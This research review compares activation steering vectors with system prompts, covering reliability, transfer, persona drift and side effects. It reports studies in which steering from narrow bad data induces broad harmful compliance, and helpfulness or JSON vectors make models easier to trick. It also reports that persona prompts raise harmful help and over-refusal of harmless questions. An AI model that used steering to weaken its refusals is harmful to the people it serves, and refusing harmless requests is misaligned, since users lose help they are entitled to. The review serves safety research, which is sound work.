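Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure how the effect of steering varies from input to input. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each usually about a single behavior or opinion. For each question, they recorded the log-odds of the answer that matches the behavior at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a line to the results. The vector works on a question if the line's slope is positive, and moves the model away from the behavior if it is negative.

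An average can hide these reversals. The table gives invented log-odds for five questions, where a positive number means the model prefers the matching answer.

| Question | No steering | Change from vector A | Result | Change from vector B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | +4.0 | 2.0 | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | −1.0 | +3.0 | 2.0 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0.5 | +1.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.9 | 1.4 |
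| 5 | 1.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +1.0 | 2.5 |
| Average | −0.3 | +1.0 | 0.7 | +1.0 | 0.7 |

Both vectors raise the average by 1.0 and increase the number of matching answers from two to three. But vector A makes the model stop choosing the matching answer on questions 4 and 5, where it chose that answer without steering. Vector B doesn't push the model away from the matching answer on any question.

In several of Tan and colleagues' datasets, the steering vector moved the model away from the intended behavior on almost half of the questions. How well steering worked depended more on the behavior than on the model. Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were usually easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

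Part of the variation came from the answer format. On one set of corrigibility questions, the vector worked better when the answer matching the target behavior was labeled B, but on questions about whether the model knows it is a language model, it worked better when that answer was labeled A. The researchers had balanced the labels in the training examples, so the vector didn't just encode a letter. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter wouldn't remove the effect, because the letter changed how far steering moved the answer. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

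### What predicts reliability

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets, using 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. At a strength of 1, steering lowered the log-odds of the answer that matched the target behavior on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Because this counts any drop, however small, the model's answer changed less often.

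One of two warning signs in the training examples is that their activation differences point in different directions. Suppose two pairs of examples give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). The steering vector is their average, (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) are just as long, but their average is only (1, 0). It has a similarity of 0.32 with each, so it describes both poorly. In real datasets, a higher average cosine similarity between the vector and the individual differences predicted a larger effect and fewer reversals.

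*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same datasets, shows how much of each difference cancels out. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones.

The other warning sign is overlap between the two groups of examples along the vector. Braun and colleagues measured this with d′, the same measure Hundia and colleagues used to choose a layer. When the groups overlap, an activation's position along the vector is a poor predictor of the model's answer, so moving the activation is less likely to help.

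Bas and Novak found no such relationship across their 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. But the studies measured different things. Bas and Novak scored written replies and measured the distance between the two groups, while d′ also accounts for the spread within each group. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, built vectors for six occupational roles, such as a cashier and a law professor. Their vectors for Llama 3.1 8B were consistent and easy to tell apart but barely changed its replies. Poor agreement among the examples is therefore a good reason to distrust a vector, but a vector can still have little effect when its examples agree and are well separated.

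### Why better training prompts help little

Braun's thesis tested whether a steering vector becomes more reliable when it is built from examples that express the behavior more clearly. It compared seven kinds of training prompt, which used different combinations of an instruction, five worked examples and a prefilled answer. All seven shifted behavior in the intended direction on average, but each had the opposite effect on between 29% and 43% of the test questions. This share ranged from 9.5% to 22.5% on the six most steerable datasets and was around half on the six least steerable.

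Braun's explanation is that a steering vector can only make one fixed change. If the change needed for a behavior differs from question to question, a new training prompt produces another fixed vector with the same limitation. The vectors from different prompts pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. More data wouldn't have helped much, since about 150 pairs were enough to make most vectors stable.

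Braun found that adding an instruction made the training differences agree much more closely but didn't make steering more reliable. Every example contained the same instruction, so the differences may have agreed more because they all shared whatever it added. Agreement is probably more useful for predicting which behaviors can be steered reliably than for choosing between ways of building a vector.

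Better training data may still help, though. All the test questions used the original format, which may have favored vectors built from it. The effects of different vectors correlated much less on individual questions than across datasets, and some correlations were negative, so one vector may work on a question where another has the opposite of the intended effect. The results also come from one 2023 model choosing between fixed answers. When Hundia and colleagues tested written replies from Qwen 3.5 9B, changing where they recorded the activations turned an almost useless survival-instinct vector into a very effective one.

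Braun tested the vectors on questions without instructions, so there is no comparable figure for how often an instruction shifts the same model's behavior in the wrong direction. Prompts can backfire, though. When Mahajan and colleagues gave Claude models the values the models had stated, the models' choices matched those values less well.

### How much a prompt's wording matters

Two people can word the same request differently and get different results, a source of unreliability that a finished vector doesn't have. In *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of how novel a model's writing is, Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the original request and 5.27, 6.27, 7.40, 7.67 and 7.97 with five rewordings. This range is probably wider than usual, because rewording changed this model's scores the most and each rewording had only ten responses.

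Wording mattered much less in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which tests a choice closer to a value. In one question, rain is falling on an unframed watercolor and on a healthy dog in a waterproof coat, and the model has to decide which to protect. The researchers reworded 262 such questions and had two judges reject any version that changed the meaning. They found no statistically reliable shift in how often four models put the living being first. However, this is also an average, so shifts in opposite directions on individual questions could have canceled out.

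Studies of ordinary tasks suggest that a prompt may work better or worse when reworded. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews a study in which even strong models did substantially worse with some prompts than with others that meant the same thing, and it was often impossible to predict which prompt would do worst. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested five chat models on 120 tasks and found that certain kinds of rewording, such as changes in vocabulary or sentence structure, could have improved their performance. Both studies measured task performance, so they don't show how much wording affects a persona or a value.

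A steering vector's direction depends on the prompts used to build it, but rephrasing a request afterward doesn't change the vector. Braun's results suggest that the choice of these prompts has little effect on average performance. Resampling the answers to the same prompts matters even less. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues built each role vector 30 times from newly sampled answers, and the versions had average cosine similarities of about 0.90 or higher.

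These separate studies don't establish that vectors are less sensitive to wording than prompts are. To test this directly, researchers could word one instruction in ten ways, use each wording both as a prompt and to build a vector, and compare how much the results vary within each method.

### Under a different system prompt

Operators rarely use a vector under exactly the conditions in which they built it. Tan and colleagues tested the effect of changed instructions by building vectors from plain questions and applying them when the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behavior. They also tested direct conflicts. For example, they built a vector under a system prompt that encouraged the behavior and applied it with a user message that discouraged it.

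They measured transfer by comparing the original vector with one built in the new setting:

relative steerability = effect of the original vector / effect of a vector built in the new setting

If the original vector raises the log-odds by 0.6 per unit of strength and the new one by 0.8, the relative steerability is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The comparison shows whether a weak effect comes from poor transfer or from a setting in which any such vector would have little effect.

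Vectors that worked well on plain questions usually worked well under the new instructions, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.69 in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. But the effects were weaker on average, particularly in Qwen, and for several behaviors the vectors transferred poorly. Transfer was better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings, although this relationship was weak. This is inconvenient for operators, who usually want steering to make a model do something it wouldn't do otherwise.

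More recent results on larger models are much better. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that told it to hide a mistake from a user or to dismiss a user's distress. Steering toward honesty or compassion largely restored the intended behavior in written replies, and results were similar with Qwen 3.6 27B.

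Two of the methods steer only tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary. Suppose the boundary along the honesty direction is at 0, the target is 3, and a token's activation is at −2. One method moves the activation to 3, and the other reflects it across the boundary to 2. Neither would change an activation at 1, because it is already on the right side.

The same honesty vector also worked on tasks quite unlike its training examples. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

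| Test | Without honesty steering | Move to target | Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Games won by the honest players in Among Us | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| MASK, after fine-tuning on risky financial advice | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

In Among Us, some players are impostors who win by lying. The researchers steered only the impostors, so a higher figure means that the impostors gave themselves away more often. In the last row, fine-tuning on risky advice had made the model less honest, but a vector built before that fine-tuning still worked.

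These results look very different from those of Wang and colleagues, whose honesty vector had little effect on Claude models. Herbster and colleagues credit better training data and a careful search for the right layer. They used 50 scenarios per behavior, while Wang and colleagues used a single pair of examples. Braun found that better training prompts help little, but that is compatible with this explanation because Braun started with hundreds of pairs.

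Herbster and colleagues used honest and compassionate system prompts as the benchmark for steering. They didn't test whether adding an honest instruction to the hostile prompt would have worked as well as the vector. Their results show that a vector can overcome a hostile prompt and carry over to new tasks, but not that it does so better than another prompt would.

### Outside the role's own field

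Sampedro Mazon and colleagues compared the methods directly on new subjects. Each of their six roles answered the same 90 questions, 15 from its own field and 75 from the fields of the other roles. For every question, they subtracted the model's activation under its default prompt from its activation under the role prompt, then averaged the differences. A reply counted as a success if GPT-4.1 mini rated it fully in role and coherent. These are the success rates for Qwen 2.5 7B:

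| Questions | Role prompt | Role vector |
|---|---|---|
| From the role's own field | 80.0% | 55.6% |
| From other fields | 25.6% | 27.3% |

The prompt worked much better than steering in the role's own field, perhaps because it described how someone in that job reasons about the subject. On other subjects, the two methods performed the same. A law professor's answer to a question about sport might show the role only in small habits, so full marks are hard to get.

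Adding a weak vector to the role prompt raised the overall success rate by 5 to 8 percentage points, except in two settings where the researchers found no vector strength that kept the replies coherent enough. On Llama 3.1 8B, the vector alone scored about 20 points below the prompt. Han and colleagues' value vectors carried over to other languages in Qwen 2.5 7B but not in the 1.5B version.

### How system prompts fade

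Models gradually stop following their system prompts as conversations get longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found substantial drift within eight rounds. The usual explanation is that the prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the text grows. If a model attended equally to every token, a 100-token prompt would get 20% of the attention in a 500-token conversation but only 0.5% in one of 20,000 tokens. Real models don't spread their attention evenly, so these figures illustrate the explanation but don't predict how much influence a prompt will have.

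Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested seven models, including Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The system prompt gave each model one of eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000. The researchers paused each conversation at ten points to ask standard test questions, so they could compare answers to the same questions at different conversation lengths.

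The models became worse at staying in character on every measure, and their personality scores moved toward those of the same models without a persona. The conversations were well within the models' length limits, so the models still had the prompt. In most respects, the characters faded faster when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when they interviewed the character. A persona may therefore fade sooner in ordinary use than in a test with repeated questions about it.

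*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) also found a return to default behavior. Over 100 turns, GPT and DeepSeek models with a sarcastic persona became much less hostile, and a Gemini model changed less. When prompted to be cold, all three became warmer as the conversation went on.

Models can drift even without a system prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studied models without one in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations about philosophy or a user's emotional problems. So when a prompt seems to lose influence during a conversation, the conversation itself may be causing some of the change.

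*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organizations on records of long coding sessions. How far the models drifted from their usual manner varied widely, and neither model family nor reasoning ability predicted it. Restating the instruction restored that manner, but automatically summarizing the conversation to save space did not reliably do so. The models read sessions that another model had produced, so drift in their own sessions could differ.

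### Prompts and vectors over many turns

A steering vector acts on each new token at full strength, so its effect might last longer than a prompt's. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tested this with 18 conversations of 30 turns for each method. GPT-4.1 mini rated how well each reply fitted the role on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Method | Turns 1–5 | Turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 |
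| Qwen 2.5 7B | Vector | 2.42 | 2.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Both | 2.62 | 2.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Vector | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 2.44 | 2.24 |

The role faded with every method. In Qwen, the rate of decline didn't differ reliably between the vector and the prompt (p = 0.071). The vector's success rate was 13 percentage points higher over the last five turns, but the researchers chose that period after seeing their first results and treat the lead as only suggestive. Combining the two methods gave Qwen the highest initial success rate but no lasting advantage. In Llama, the role faded more slowly with the vector than with the prompt, probably because it started out weaker. At the first turn, 11.1% of steered replies succeeded, compared with 44.4% of prompted ones.

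Constant steering evidently doesn't stop the rest of the conversation from affecting the model's role. The vector adds the same amount at turn 30 as at turn 1, but at turn 30 the model is also responding to a much longer text. It made no reliable difference whether the model kept the keys and values it had computed under steering in earlier turns.

Xenos and colleagues made the other direct comparison, a 20-turn test on Qwen3 8B in which their covariance vector ended nine points ahead of a system prompt. They chose the vector's settings using only the first turn, so it wasn't tuned for long conversations. Other steering methods did much worse. The best fell from 52% to 37% successful replies, and one based on principal component analysis never reached 9%. Xenos and colleagues used topics like those in AxBench, while Sampedro Mazon and colleagues used occupational roles, which may partly explain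 the different results. Neither study gives good reason to choose an ordinary vector in the expectation that its effect will last longer than a prompt's.

Steering can maintain a behavior while making the text worse. In Herbster and colleagues' conversations, which lasted five turns for honesty and ten for compassion, all the methods maintained the behavior against the hostile system prompt. But ordinary steering made Llama 3.3 70B repeat itself more, both within replies and across turns, and its replies became less coherent when it was steered toward compassion. Steering only the tokens on the wrong side of the boundary caused less repetition. By contrast, the prompted replies in Xenos and colleagues' test stayed fluent but went off topic.

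Both direct comparisons used ordinary system prompts without reminders. *ContextEcho* found that repeating an instruction works, so an operator could probably make a prompt's effect last longer easily. A comparison that included reminders would be fairer.

### Effects nobody asked for

Good transfer can be a problem when a steering vector contains something harmful. Earlier research showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering vectors derived from one narrow kind of bad training data can have a similar effect.

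The experiments covered six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On one safety benchmark, the share of coherent harmful replies was below 3% without steering and between 11% and 58% with it. Across two benchmarks, steering increased Qwen 3.5 27B's harmful replies in all 16 categories of harmful request, most of which were unrelated to the original data. In every model, steering produced more harmful replies than fine-tuning on the same data. Very strong steering produced fewer, but only because the text became incoherent.

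The tests consist of direct requests for harmful help, so they mainly show that the models stopped refusing. Emergent misalignment originally meant something broader, including hostile answers to harmless questions, and a model can have that problem while still refusing harmful requests. Refusals are also fairly easy to weaken by accident. Cao and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2025), who weakened them even with random vectors. However, vectors derived from secure code caused no comparable increase, so the content of the training data must matter.

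The studies that Cao and colleagues review reached different conclusions about how far the effects of steering spread. Korznikov and colleagues found that the effects of their vectors spread little from one area to another, but Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) found that vectors that made a model write vulnerable code also produced harmful answers to unrelated questions. Cao and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because the researchers built their vectors differently. This is plausible given Cao and colleagues' own result with secure code, but they didn't rerun the earlier experiments with a common method.

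Vectors with harmless purposes can also affect safety. In another study that Cao and colleagues review, vectors meant to prevent unnecessary refusals or to produce JSON made models easier to trick into giving harmful answers. Han and colleagues' compliance direction had a similar effect. Herbster and colleagues found a milder problem in Llama 3.3 70B, where activations from ordinary questions often fell near or below their honesty boundary. The method that moves tokens to a target therefore changed these activations too, which made the model less capable.

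Persona prompts also have side effects. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiments, models with a persona were more likely at the start of a conversation to help with harmful requests than models without one. They were also more likely to refuse harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python script, and they followed ordinary instructions less well. As the persona faded, the models refused more harmful requests and became more like those without a persona. But in conversations about the character, they also refused more and more harmless questions.

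Those personas included villains, so the model may have given some of its harmful replies in character. The study also used different models and tests from Cao and colleagues', so comparing their results doesn't show whether prompts or vectors have worse side effects. Few-shot examples are more comparable than personas to vectors derived from bad data. Afonin and colleagues (2026), cited by Cao and colleagues, found that bad examples from one narrow area in the prompt can also make a model misbehave broadly, with no change to its weights and no steering.
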